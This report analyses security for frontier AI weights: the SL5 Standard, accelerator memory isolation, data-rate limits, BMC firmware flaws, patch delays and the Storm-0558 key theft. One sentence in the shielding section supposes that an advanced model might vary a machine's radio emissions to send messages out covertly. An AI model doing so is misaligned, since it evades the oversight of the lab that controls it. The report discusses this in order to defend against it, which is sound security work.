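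The asset is also worth far more effort to an attacker than most customers' data. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. Such an attacker can also use the access to networks and suppliers that its government has built up over decades.

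States may want to sabotage models as well as steal them. In *Security*, a talk to policymakers and researchers, Thiergart (2025) argued that states would have more reason to sabotage each other's models once AI does much of AI research itself. A lab that lost weeks to corrupted training at that point might never catch up. This argument holds even if China's models become as good as American ones and China has little to gain from stealing weights.

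IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on interviews with and input from 21 cyber and hardware security experts, found that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced states. The study argues that companies will probably spend too little on prevention because they pay for their own losses after a break-in but not for the harm to national security. This applies to both hyperscalers and labs. The study rests on expert judgment and did not test any data center. It also acknowledges that foreign hackers frequently break into high-security government systems, so copying government practice would not guarantee protection.

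### What the SL5 Standard asks for

The SL5 Standard is the most detailed public attempt to describe the security needed to withstand a determined state. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025, wrote it with security engineers from labs, government specialists and data center companies. Contributors include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former security chief of Google's cloud, although they do not necessarily endorse the whole document. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

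The standard is an *overlay* on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls that US government agencies and many companies already use. Many of the controls contain blanks for each organization to fill in. Control SC-49, for example, requires hardware to enforce the separation between security domains but leaves the organization to name the domains. The overlay names an AI accelerator and its host server, then explains what the separation must achieve. A security team that already follows the catalog can easily see what SL5 would add.

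Version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted that May, covers only requirements with long lead times. A lab can change its password rules in a week, but it can't easily add shielding to a finished building, and a chipmaker has to design security features into a chip before sending it to the factory. A lab that met every requirement in the draft would therefore still need most of the controls in existing high-security rules.

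The design starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. It contains *Weight Enclaves*, smaller isolated networks for the machines that handle the weights of the most sensitive models. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Researchers can run experimental code in confined environments elsewhere on the network, but only tested and signed code can run in an enclave.

### The accelerator as its own security domain

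In an ordinary AI server, the main processor, or *host*, controls the accelerators and can usually read their memory. An attacker who takes over the host's operating system can therefore access the weights. SC-49 requires the accelerator itself to restrict which parts of its memory the host can read, and the host must be unable to override those restrictions even with full administrator rights.

Together with related controls, this produces the following sequence:

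1. The accelerator proves its identity and firmware version to whoever holds the weights.
2. The weights arrive encrypted, passing through a host that cannot read them.
3. The accelerator shuts the host out of the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
4. It does its calculations and exchanges encrypted data with other accelerators.
5. It encrypts anything that has to leave, and only then lets the host back in.

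Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which preceded Vera Rubin, fall short of this standard. Thiergart and colleagues note that Blackwell's memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected environment in the main processor. The TEE.fail attack exploited that dependence. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise for the commercial products. The standard requires protection against tampering wherever the accelerator holds unencrypted data, including its computing cores.

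Even an accelerator that met SC-49 could leak weights through what the standard calls a *composition attack*. The host still chooses which approved operations run and in what order. Suppose one operation copies data between two areas of memory and another returns the contents of the second area as output. Each is harmless alone, but a hostile host could use the first to copy the weights into the second area and the other to output them.

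Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defenses. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the accelerator's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. Alternatively, a lab could combine many small operations into larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or in combination. The lab could do this without the chipmaker's help, but its engineers would have more work whenever they changed a model. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training.

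### Encrypted links inside and between buildings

Control SC-8(1) requires accelerators in an enclave to encrypt everything they send to one another, so that someone who taps a cable learns nothing. Commercial products come closer to meeting this than any other accelerator requirement, if Nvidia's and AMD's claims for their newest racks hold up. VentureBeat reports that the links in a Rubin rack can carry 260 terabytes per second, twice as much as in the Blackwell rack it replaces, so the encryption has to be very fast.

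The SL5 Standard's rules for links between sites conflict with the way hyperscalers now train large models. Guo and Tomlinson describe how Microsoft connects distant data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cables so that they can work together on training one model almost in real time, and warn that these connections give attackers new places to intercept traffic. The standard prohibits direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Large amounts of data would have to be moved on encrypted drives, perhaps once a day, and the standard acknowledges that this could make training across several sites infeasible.

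Traffic on the wider SL5 network can pass between buildings, but only through two encryption devices in series, each from a different supplier, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues list as one of their main open questions whether even this would keep out the most capable states.

### A limit on how fast data can leave

Control SC-7(10) takes advantage of the size of the weights. It requires hardware that limits how much data can leave an enclave each second, whatever the software on either side does. If a model's weights take up S bits and the limit is r bits per second, copying them through that connection takes at least

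t = S / r

An attacker could copy a 2-terabyte model (16 trillion bits), for example, over an ordinary data center connection of 10 gigabits per second in about 27 minutes. With a limit of 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take 185 days, even if the attacker had the whole connection and nobody noticed. That limit would still allow about 125,000 characters of plain text per second, which might be enough for a lab's own researchers but not for a public chatbot. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten the theft to 46 days, though the model might work slightly less well.

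The standard doesn't set a numerical limit, because the right limit depends on the model and the threat. It also assumes that the weights are much larger than the results that have to cross the boundary. Labs could reduce the outgoing data by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave.

The bandwidth limit works only if it covers every way data can leave, which IAPS lists as the main network, the management network and hidden channels. The management network connects the servers' BMCs, and *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) warns that an attack there could spread across a whole cluster. A lab would gain little by limiting its main connection to 1 megabit per second if it let a contractor reach the BMCs over a line without that limit.

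Limiting outgoing data does not protect research secrets, because they may be only a few lines of code and an employee can memorize them. In a separate report, RAND identified 44 ways to attack such secrets and defined a second set of five security levels for protecting them.

### Shielding, and who may enter

Electronic equipment's faint radio emissions and patterns of power use can reveal what it is processing. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure them. Outside researchers can't easily check, because manufacturers keep their designs secret.

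The SL5 Standard requires labs to build their sites to an applicable part of ICD 705, the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms that hold their secrets. Racks in a Weight Enclave also need their own shielding, which must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The standard requires this partly because an advanced model might deliberately vary a machine's emissions to send messages out. Whether every rack needs the full 100 decibels is still undecided.

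The personnel rules would change daily work more. Only staff in the most heavily vetted of five tiers could enter the protected area unescorted, and two of them would always have to be present. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, would need continuous supervision. A lab would need many escorts at a site where hardware fails every day. Partners manage Anthropic's new data centers, so Anthropic would have to apply the rules to the partners' staff as well.

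### How existing designs compare

The SL5 Standard doesn't assess any hyperscaler. The comparison below relies on what the companies have published, so a hyperscaler may meet more of the requirements than the comparison shows.

| Requirement | Hyperscalers' published designs | What a lab can buy or build |
|---|---|---|
| Verified and measured boot firmware | Meet it for servers, with less detail on accelerators | Available in servers and some chips |
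| Two people for sensitive actions | Google requires joint approval, though not under the standard's vetting rules | A lab can set this up itself |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | Partly described | Claimed for the newest Nvidia and AMD racks |
| Accelerator that controls its own memory, whatever the host does | Not shown | No product on sale shown to meet it |
| Tamper protection for computing cores | Not shown | No product on sale shown to meet it |
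| No outside connection, and a hardware limit on data leaving the enclave | Not met in ordinary public clouds | A lab could build this |
| Shielded buildings and racks | Not shown for ordinary public clouds | Shielding exists, but its fit with AI racks is unclear |

Hyperscalers do best on the requirements that apply to any server, such as checking firmware. These are also the requirements that a lab can most easily meet by buying products. The hardest requirements concern the inside of the accelerator, and a hyperscaler that buys from Nvidia has to wait for the same chips as a lab. Google and Amazon could add the missing features to the accelerators they design themselves, but neither has said publicly that it will meet SC-49.

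### Sabotage and the limits of monitoring

Companies usually look for intruders by inspecting traffic as it enters or leaves a network. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between accelerators, and the Foundation for American Innovation found that the usual inspection points do not exist there. Even if they did, the traffic might move too fast to inspect. The foundation also compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and ISO 27001, with the needs of a single-owner site that trains frontier models. It found that the standards work well in the environments they were written for but leave gaps at such a site. For example, none of them adequately covers checkpoints, the saved copies of a model's weights.

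Sabotage may be harder to notice than theft because faulty chips can cause the same symptoms. Guo and Tomlinson describe *silent data corruption*, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. Many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers made a model substantially less accurate by disturbing a GPU's memory. An engineer who finds a model performing slightly worse than expected would have little reason to suspect an intelligence service and would probably just replace the chip.

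Guo and Tomlinson's draft for NIST offers only general remedies, such as hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and constant checks on every user and device. It covers the computing environment and leaves buildings, suppliers and staff to separate work, although the SL5 Standard requires some of its largest changes in those areas. It also finds that AI data centers still lack established security standards of their own. IAPS had made the same complaint and recommended that NIST write a standard in stages, starting with current best practice. NIST accepted comments on its draft until late September 2026.

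### RAND's design for sites that only run models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about a narrower problem. It proposes purpose-built SL5 sites that only run finished models, which RAND says organizations could build now with proven technology.

The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and connects them through *data diodes*, devices that let data through in only one direction. In a typical data diode, one end of an optical fiber has a transmitter but no receiver, so no software flaw can make it accept data from the other side. A site that answers questions must still send the answers out, and an attacker could try to hide pieces of the weights in them. RAND therefore also uses formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof AWS applied to its Isolation Engine, to check the rules for passing data between the parts.

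To be this secure, the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and few people allowed inside. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but acknowledges that these restrictions make them unsuitable for general use. A frontier lab changes its training software constantly, so it could not run its main research this way, though it might use such a site to serve a model to a government agency.

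RAND claims that these sites are possible today, while the SL5 Standard finds that current accelerators have gaps. Both may be right, because fixed software and strict separation leave an attacker fewer chances to exploit a weak accelerator. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so nobody has yet shown that the complete system works.

### Estimates of where labs stand

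Labs do not publish their security levels, and public estimates are opinions. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward a solid SL3, and that a few might have started on parts of SL4. She thought some were much further behind. She called this her own assessment and did not explain how she reached it. Labs have announced new security measures since then, so the estimate may be out of date.

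RAND's report on research secrets is compatible with her view. It says that the measures for its lower levels resemble good industry practice, which most frontier developers "might already be implementing". *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the task force's parent organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, says that current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. The institute expects AI to automate much of AI research before labs reach that level. These forecasts call for some caution because the task force exists to promote SL5, but none of the labs or hyperscalers discussed here has published evidence of reaching it.

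### The reply: cost, speed and a realistic starting point

Critics of this position can point to how much SL5 would slow research. Under the draft standard, engineers could not write and test code interactively inside an enclave. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its weights, so their code would need testing and approval before every new experiment. A lab that accepted these delays while its rivals did not could lose its lead, and a less careful competitor might then hold the most valuable weights.

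Thiergart accepts much of this. She said that the usual government practice of dividing information among small groups would reduce labs' productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry. Labs also employ many foreign citizens whom they couldn't easily replace, and few engineers want to move to a remote data center. She called it an open question whether a lab could run models for users at all under SL5. To reduce these problems, the standard allows protected offices in cities and private vetting in place of government clearances, but its drafters are unsure whether private vetting would be good enough against a major state.

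The task force wants labs to prepare the buildings, chips and staff in advance, so that they can wait to apply the strictest rules until a model becomes dangerous enough. This answers the objection about slower research well, but it answers the objection about money less well, because a lab would have to pay for shielding and special hardware years before it knew whether it needed them.

The other main reply is that existing cloud practice is the only realistic base. The SL5 Standard supports this, since its drafters plan to build the full version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for clouds that hold secret information. Amazon and Microsoft already run separate clouds at that level. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise recommends starting from SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems and adding what AI clusters need. Hyperscalers also have the most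 practice at tracking firmware, which an SL5 site would still need to do.

Intermediate levels are also worth reaching because they can stop weaker attackers, even if they would not stop the best. Most attackers are not a major state's top-priority operation, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers more capable. RAND is working on a standard for SL3 as well. That standard was on the program of a July workshop on AI data centers held by NIST (2026), along with a talk on SL5.

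Hyperscalers and labs both depend on governments to reach SL5, the top security level. The best encryption devices in the SL5 Standard are available only to the US government and its contractors, and a program for trusted chip factories is largely restricted to them too. Nevo proposes a national effort to reach SL5, and Thiergart thinks reaching it will require industry and government to work together in a way that the lower levels do not. But some decisions can't wait for such an effort. Anthropic already has about a dozen data centers under construction, and if their walls go up without shielding, adding it later will be expensive whether a lab or a hyperscaler runs the machines.

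## Whether bought servers can be kept trustworthy

Labs are ordering servers now, years before any of their sites could reach SL5. Other companies wrote most of the firmware on those servers. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centers and warn that the rush for AI hardware has created a poorly secured supply chain. Defenders of the hyperscalers argue that a company that buys finished servers can't control their firmware well enough, while others think a careful buyer can.

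A lab that buys its servers decides which firmware versions may run, how quickly to install an update and who can reach the BMCs. But it usually can't fix a flaw itself, because the server should accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The lab's security therefore depends partly on how quickly manufacturers fix flaws and whether the fixes work, and their record on both is mixed.

### Who writes and signs the firmware

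A single AI server can contain parts from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware, according to Eclypsium's *AI is Critical Infrastructure*. (Eclypsium sells firmware monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.) Even one part's firmware may pass through several companies. AMI, an American firm, writes BMC software called MegaRAC. SecurityWeek lists Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia among the companies whose devices contain AMI's BMC products. AMI sends its code to the server makers, and each maker adapts it, signs the result and passes it to customers. When AMI fixes a flaw, the fix has to go through the same steps.

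The usual arrangement for bought servers looks like this, though contracts and products vary:

| Component | Who writes a fix | Who signs it | What the buyer controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMC | A supplier such as AMI, then the server maker | The server maker | Passwords, network access and when to update |
| Boot firmware | A firmware supplier, then the server maker | The server maker | When to update, and often which operating systems may start |
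| Main processor | Intel, AMD or another chipmaker | The chipmaker | When to update |
| Accelerator | The chip's designer | The designer, plus the owner on some chips with Caliptra | When to update, and sometimes a veto |
| Network card or drive | The card or drive maker | The same company | When to update and which products to buy |

Buyers can inspect more of this code than they might expect. HD Moore, a co-founder of the network security company runZero, collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors of BMCs and similar devices. In his August 2026 talk *Lights Out*, he reported that ordinary tools could unpack a full file system from the firmware of 33 of those vendors without any secret keys. Earlier, an Nvidia team found 18 flaws in BMC firmware without having its source code. Nvidia said that in one case the login code lacked several basic defenses standard in modern software.

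Frontier labs may be unusually good at such inspections, because AI models now do much of the work. Moore's models processed 38 billion tokens (pieces of text) in a month of research. He also had eight models examine the same module of HPE firmware, in which he was tracking 12 weaknesses. All eight models found half of the weaknesses, but seven missed at least one. A lab would therefore benefit from comparing results from several models, though attackers can do the same.

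A buyer can test its servers and find a flaw, but may still be unable to fix it alone. Security testers at CoreWeave, a GPU cloud company that buys servers, found that an administrator of a Supermicro BMC could run unintended commands. Supermicro acknowledged the flaw in June 2026 in its *Vulnerability Disclosure*, but CoreWeave still needed Supermicro to sign the repaired firmware.

A buyer can refuse an update or test it on a few machines first. It can also remove a version from its list of approved measurements, but the server may still start that version unless the manufacturer's firmware lets the buyer raise the hardware's minimum version number. This matters because Moore's attacks forced devices back to older firmware where necessary.

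OpenBMC, an open-source alternative to MegaRAC, gives a lab more control because the lab can read the code, fix it and build its own version. But the server will start that version only if the manufacturer lets the lab install its own signing key, so the lab should get the manufacturer's agreement before ordering.

### A BMC flaw that attackers exploited

In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* described a flaw in MegaRAC that let anyone who could reach a server's management interface take control without a password. The BMC could treat an outsider's request as coming from its own server. An attacker could then replace firmware, damage the hardware, or force servers into a restart loop that the operator could not stop.

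Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in an HPE server, an Asus server and an ASRock Rack device, and expected to find it in others. AMI had fixed a similar flaw in 2023. Eclypsium did not know whether the new one came from an incomplete fix or from a change elsewhere in the code.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMI released its fix on March 11. According to Network World, HPE had an update ready nine days later, on March 20, for the affected server, the Cray XD670, which customers use for AI. Lenovo's update appeared on April 17, 37 days after AMI's fix. Asus dated its updates between March 12 and 28, but Network World could not confirm when Asus had posted them.

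On June 25, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA (2025)). It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. Federal agencies had until July 16 to deal with it (NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*). CISA named neither the attackers nor the victims. By June 25, Lenovo's customers had had 69 days to install the update, so a well-organized buyer could have been protected. However, the attacks may have begun before the listing.

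Other AMI fixes have taken far longer to reach customers. Eclypsium published an earlier set of flaws in December 2022. Bull, a French server maker, was still waiting for statements from its suppliers in April 2024, according to the revision history of *AMI MegaRAC BMC Multiple Vulnerabilities*, its bulletin on AMI flaws from 2022 onward.

Eclypsium began looking for those flaws because AMI's internal files had appeared online, and it feared that criminals were studying the files too. It traced them to a ransomware attack on the supply chain. A lab can be exposed by a break-in at a supplier with which it has no contract, even if it inspects its own servers thoroughly.

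### Fixes that failed, and keys that leaked

Supermicro's servers are common in GPU clusters. In January 2025, the company released a fix for a flaw that let attackers replace firmware on its boards. An Nvidia researcher had found the flaw, according to Particle.news' *New Supermicro BMC Flaws Let Malicious Firmware Evade Verification*. Binarly, a firmware security company, later found the fix incomplete and discovered another flaw that allowed the same kind of attack, as *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reported.

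Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* confirms that specially crafted firmware could pass the BMC's signature check on certain boards. These flaws are more troubling than AMI's because they defeated the check that buyers rely on to reject malicious firmware. Supermicro released further updates, but until then customers who had installed the January fix were vulnerable for months while believing they were protected. A root of trust listed on a specification sheet is therefore weak evidence of security until someone has tried to bypass it.

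Particle.news reported that Binarly's findings also raised concerns about how Supermicro manages its signing keys and led to calls for a separate key for each product. If one key signs the firmware for many products, leaking it endangers all of them, and the manufacturer can't revoke it without updating every one.

A leaked key caused this kind of damage in PKfail, a case that Binarly disclosed in 2024. *Secure boot*, the feature that stops a server from loading an unapproved operating system, depends on a platform key. Whoever holds the private half of that key can change what the server accepts. AMI had supplied a test key, marked as untrustworthy, for manufacturers to replace before shipping. Makers including Dell and Supermicro left it in some products, and the private half had leaked online. More than 200 models were affected. Most servers let their owner install a new platform key,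 so a lab can fix this by checking for test keys when machines arrive and replacing them.

### What researchers found in 2026

Some of the latest problems arise without any action by the manufacturer. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found 36,872 BMCs on the public internet, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). About two-thirds gave strangers data they could use to guess an administrator's password. The cause is a weakness in IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers. Researchers have known about the weakness since 2013.

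Supermicro's factory passwords consist of ten capital letters, and Lava estimated that eight GPUs could try every combination in about an hour. Lava found two guessable factory passwords at an American company that rents out GPU servers, and the company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. A lab can set longer passwords. Each extra random letter multiplies the guessing time by 26, so the same eight GPUs would need about 52 years for 14 letters. On many servers, the lab can also turn off IPMI and use a newer protocol instead.

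Moore's findings are harder for a buyer to deal with. He reported 123 confirmed flaws and drafted warnings for eight vendors. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists Dell, HPE, Fujitsu, Supermicro, OpenBMC and AMI's MegaRAC among the affected products. The new flaws raised the share of BMCs that an attacker could easily take over in Moore's sample of internal networks from about 12 percent to 30 percent. TechSpot reported that nearly 29 percent of 126,761 BMCs inside corporate networks had at least one critical flaw. The figures suggest that many operators neglect their BMCs, though ordinary companies' servers may be a poor guide to a new AI cluster.

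The flaws also affected Nvidia's BlueField network processors, which are made for AI and run management software derived from OpenBMC. Kerner's *Out of band, out of mind* described the flaws as largely unpatched when Moore presented them in August. runZero published the details of the OpenBMC flaws on September 15 in *Lights Out* (todb, 2026). It planned to publish the rest as each vendor's disclosure process ended, so it is too early to compare how long the vendors took.

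A lab waiting for a fix can block attackers' access to the BMC. In April 2026, Cisco fixed a flaw in its server controller that let attackers change users' passwords. There was no workaround, but blocking access to the management interface would probably have reduced the risk, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026).

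On many servers, the BMC can share a network port with the main processor, so if its settings reset, it may join the ordinary server network unnoticed. Moore recommends separate ports, and a separate virtual network for each BMC where possible, so that an attacker who takes over one BMC can't reach the others. The server's operating system often also has its own connection to the BMC, which requires no password. A lab that isolates the management network but leaves that connection open is still vulnerable to anyone who gains full control of a training server.

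### Whether the hyperscalers had the same flaws

Hyperscalers use some of the same code as everyone else. Kerner lists Google as an OpenBMC user, and Eclypsium included hyperscalers among the operators the AMI flaw could affect. Neither source shows that attackers could have reached a vulnerable BMC in a hyperscaler's fleet, and no hyperscaler has published a count of its affected machines.

Google's limits on BMC connections should have blocked the OpenBMC attack, because the attack uses IPMI's login process and the limits rule out IPMI. Google's proxy should do the same for outside designs, and Amazon's private BMC connections should keep out attackers on the data center's network. Microsoft's firmware measurements would help against genuine but flawed firmware only after Microsoft removed that version from the approved list. These are inferences from the companies' own descriptions, and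 an exception on some older server could make any of them wrong.

Shared code can also help buyers. In 2021, OpenBMC had a flaw that let attackers bypass its login and take full control of a system. Vulners' *CVE-2021-39296* links to an advisory about it from Google's security researchers, whose work could benefit anyone who used OpenBMC. But five years later, Moore found another way past OpenBMC's IPMI login, so a hyperscaler's attention doesn't guarantee that shared code is safe.

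Hyperscalers also depend on outside manufacturers for GPU servers. Nvidia publishes the updates for the management controllers in its DGX servers and HGX GPU boards, for example in its *Security Bulletin* (2025). A cloud company that buys those boards has to wait for Nvidia's fix, just as a lab does, unless Nvidia provides it early. The hyperscalers' advantage is therefore largest on servers they design themselves and smaller on the Nvidia systems that many labs want.

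Rented servers aren't guaranteed to be trustworthy either. In 2019, Eclypsium showed that a customer who rented an entire cloud server could leave malicious BMC firmware behind for the next customer. Google says it re-measures servers between customers who rent whole machines. A lab that rents from a smaller cloud company should ask whether that company does the same.

### What a slow fix costs

An example with assumed numbers shows how much the manufacturer's delay matters. Suppose attackers can use a flaw from day 0 against a cluster of N servers. A fix arrives after d days, and the operator installs it at an even rate over the next T days. The average server is then vulnerable for the whole wait plus half of the rollout, so the total exposure in server-days is

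E = N(d + T/2)

In a cluster of 12,500 servers, a fast operator gets the fix in 14 days and installs it over 10. The average server waits half the rollout, so the cluster spends 12,500 × (14 + 5) = 237,500 server-days without the fix. A slow operator gets the fix in 60 days and installs it over 30, which gives 12,500 × (60 + 15) = 937,500 server-days, almost four times as many.

The longer wait for the fix accounts for 575,000 of the 700,000 extra server-days. Even if the slow operator stopped its whole cluster and updated every server in a single day, its exposure would still be 756,250 server-days. A lab with one tenant and few server models might well install updates faster than a hyperscaler, but that can't make up for a manufacturer that takes two months to supply the fix.

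The real dates for the AMI flaw show a similar difference between suppliers. With a 10-day rollout, 12,500 HPE servers would have been exposed for a total of 175,000 server-days after AMI's fix, and the same number of Lenovo servers for 525,000. A lab that orders thousands of machines can write a deadline for security fixes into the contract, and should probably prefer a supplier that delivers fixes quickly to one that is slightly cheaper.

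An operator can reduce its exposure further by excluding unpatched machines, as Google does when it issues credentials that only patched servers can unlock. A lab could get the same effect by withholding the weights. Excluded machines do no work until they have the fix, so the operator pays for the extra security in lost computing:

| Policy | Fast operator: exposed | Fast operator: idle | Slow operator: exposed | Slow operator: idle |
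|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exclude | 237,500 | 0 | 937,500 | 0 |
| Exclude unpatched machines once the fix arrives | 175,000 | 62,500 | 750,000 | 187,500 |
| Exclude every machine from day 0 | 0 | 237,500 | 0 | 937,500 |

All figures are in server-days. An unpatched machine is safe only while idle, so the operator loses one server-day of computing for every server-day of exposure it avoids. If the fast operator excludes unpatched machines once the fix arrives, it loses as much computing as it would by shutting down the cluster for five days. The slow operator loses the equivalent of 15 days. The real loss could be higher, since a large training job may not run at all on half of its machines. Under the last policy, the slow operator would lose 75 days of computing, and few labs would accept that policy without evidence of an attack in progress.

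Excluding servers that haven't been updated works much better when only a few remain. Rollouts are uneven because some machines are in repair and others fail to update. If 2 percent of the cluster, or 250 servers, missed the update and stayed in use for another 180 days, they would add 45,000 server-days of exposure. Excluding them until they were updated would reduce capacity by only 2 percent. An attacker may need just one vulnerable server to reach a checkpoint, so the risk from the last few machines is out of proportion to their number. New machines also need to be excluded until they are updated, since Eclypsium says equipment almost always arrives with old firmware.

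The formula treats all exposure as equal. A server whose BMC no attacker can reach is much safer than one on the public internet, even if both are unpatched, so isolating servers until they are patched may reduce risk more than a faster rollout. An update doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it, so after patching a serious flaw a lab would also have to check its servers for altered firmware.

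### Google's and Amazon's chips in other buildings

Some protections on a hyperscaler's chips, such as the Google TPUs that Anthropic leases, should still work in a data center that the hyperscaler doesn't operate. Others depend on staff and services elsewhere.

The protections inside the chip should hold up best outside Google's own data centers. Google's design treats the chip's package as the security boundary and the circuit boards, connectors and cables around it as untrusted. Google says this is partly because it handles data in a growing variety of places. If the leased TPUs have a built-in root of trust such as Caliptra, changing their firmware should be as hard for a dishonest repair technician in Louisiana as for one in Google's own building.

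A lab gets the protections on the server's board only if Google supplies the board. A TPU rack also contains ordinary processors, network cards and BMCs. If those come from Google with Titan chips, they can still verify their firmware at start-up, but if another manufacturer supplies them, the lab has the same problems as with any bought server, even though the accelerators came from Google.

The credential service that excludes machines with old firmware runs outside the rack. Google could run it remotely for the lab's site. Revocation would then be as fast as in Google's own fleet, but Google, a competitor, could cut off the lab's machines. The site would also need a permanent connection to Google, which would be hard to reconcile with the isolated network in the SL5 Standard. The lab could instead run its own service if Google supplied the approved measurements and allowed the lab's own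 keys. If neither company runs one, the chips will still reject unsigned firmware, but machines with old, signed firmware could join training jobs.

Amazon's Nitro System depends even more on its operator, because the Nitro Controller links each server to AWS's control systems. AWS already installs Nitro-based racks, called Outposts, in customers' buildings, but it still owns them and manages them over a network connection to one of its regions. A lab that obtained Trainium chips on those terms would probably keep most of Nitro's protections. It would still depend on AWS to sign and install the firmware, so the site would be closer to a rented cloud than to a lab-run data center. Trainium chips without Nitro would need another system in its place.

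Neither company's chips come with the guards and equipment that protect its own data centers. Google's data centers, for example, have metal detectors that can catch someone leaving with a storage drive. Anthropic and its partners will have to provide their own physical security and decide who checks the drives and cards that leave for repair.

### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

The most useful evidence would be an operator's record, for each serious firmware flaw, of when the manufacturer learned of it, when the operator received a fix, and when half and then 99 percent of the fleet had installed it. No hyperscaler or frontier lab publishes these dates, but they could share them with an outside auditor without naming the servers that remain vulnerable. If hyperscalers consistently received fixes weeks earlier than labs for the same Nvidia or AMD hardware, the case for their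 having a lasting advantage would be much stronger.

A lab would learn more from a practical test than from another design review. An outside team could install an old, validly signed firmware version on a few servers in a working cluster, without telling the operators which ones, and measure how long the cluster kept assigning them jobs. It could also swap a network card for one with outdated firmware. If the lab excluded every altered machine within minutes, that would show it can use bought hardware well. If the machines were still receiving weights days later, the roots of trust on their boards would be providing little protection.

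A lab running TPUs or Trainium outside Google's or Amazon's sites could learn much of what it needs to know from the contracts, in particular who holds the firmware signing keys, who can revoke a firmware version and how soon a fix must arrive. It could then disconnect a test rack from Google or Amazon and check whether the rack still rejects old firmware.

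## How hyperscalers and labs have detected and handled real breaches

Past breaches are the best available check on the claim that a hyperscaler's size makes it better at noticing and handling attacks. The best-documented case counts against that claim, because it was a customer who told Microsoft in 2023 that someone was breaking into mailboxes on its cloud. But Microsoft's size helped it find the other victims, and labs have since missed warnings in much smaller systems.

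### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

In May 2023, a China-linked hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. It got into the accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, wrote it with Microsoft's cooperation.

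When someone signs in to a cloud service, the service issues a *token*, a short piece of data that states who the user is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, and its email servers check the signature instead of asking for the password again. In simplified form, a server accepts a token if

Verify(public key, token, signature) = true

Storm-0558 had somehow obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could sign a token in any user's name. Signed firmware has the same weakness, because anyone who obtains the key can produce a valid signature.

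Two mistakes made the stolen key far more powerful than it should have been. First, the key stayed valid after March 2021, when Microsoft had meant to retire it. Staff replaced consumer account keys by hand, and Microsoft stopped replacing them after one replacement led to a major cloud outage that year. It also had no alarm to warn staff about old keys. Second, a flaw in Microsoft's software let the key open business accounts, when it should have worked only for consumer accounts. With the key and this flaw, Storm-0558 could access essentially any Exchange Online account.

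The first mistake weakens the argument that hyperscalers are better at replacing credentials across a huge system. Microsoft caused an outage when it tried to replace its keys, then left an old key in use for 27 months after its planned retirement. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, for example every month. With monthly replacement, a thief who stole a key at a random moment could use it for about 15 days on average.

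### Why a customer noticed first

The State Department's security team detected unusual access to the department's email on June 15, 31 days after the first known break-in. The next day, a rule the team had written and nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" triggered several alerts. The rule compared the programs opening mailboxes with those that normally did so. The alerts could have been false alarms, as earlier ones had been, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft.

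The rule relied on a detailed log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a more expensive license. Few if any of the other victims had that license, and the Board heard that few organizations analyzed the log in detail anyway. The State Department detected the breach because it knew what normal activity looked like in its own mailboxes. A lab has the same advantage on its own training cluster if it collects and reviews the right records.

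Microsoft first assumed that the attackers had stolen passwords or taken over employees' devices. It realized on June 26, ten days after the State Department's call, that they were forging tokens. The Board says Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, before that realization, and does not explain the discrepancy. After the cancellation, Storm-0558 almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by phishing, which suggests that the cancellation worked.

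From then on, Microsoft's size helped the investigation. Its own systems no longer signed anything with the old key, so any token signed with it had to be a forgery. Microsoft could search for such tokens across its whole email service and identify victims who could not have found out themselves. It gave the incident its highest urgency rating and had teams investigate 46 hypotheses about how the key had been stolen.

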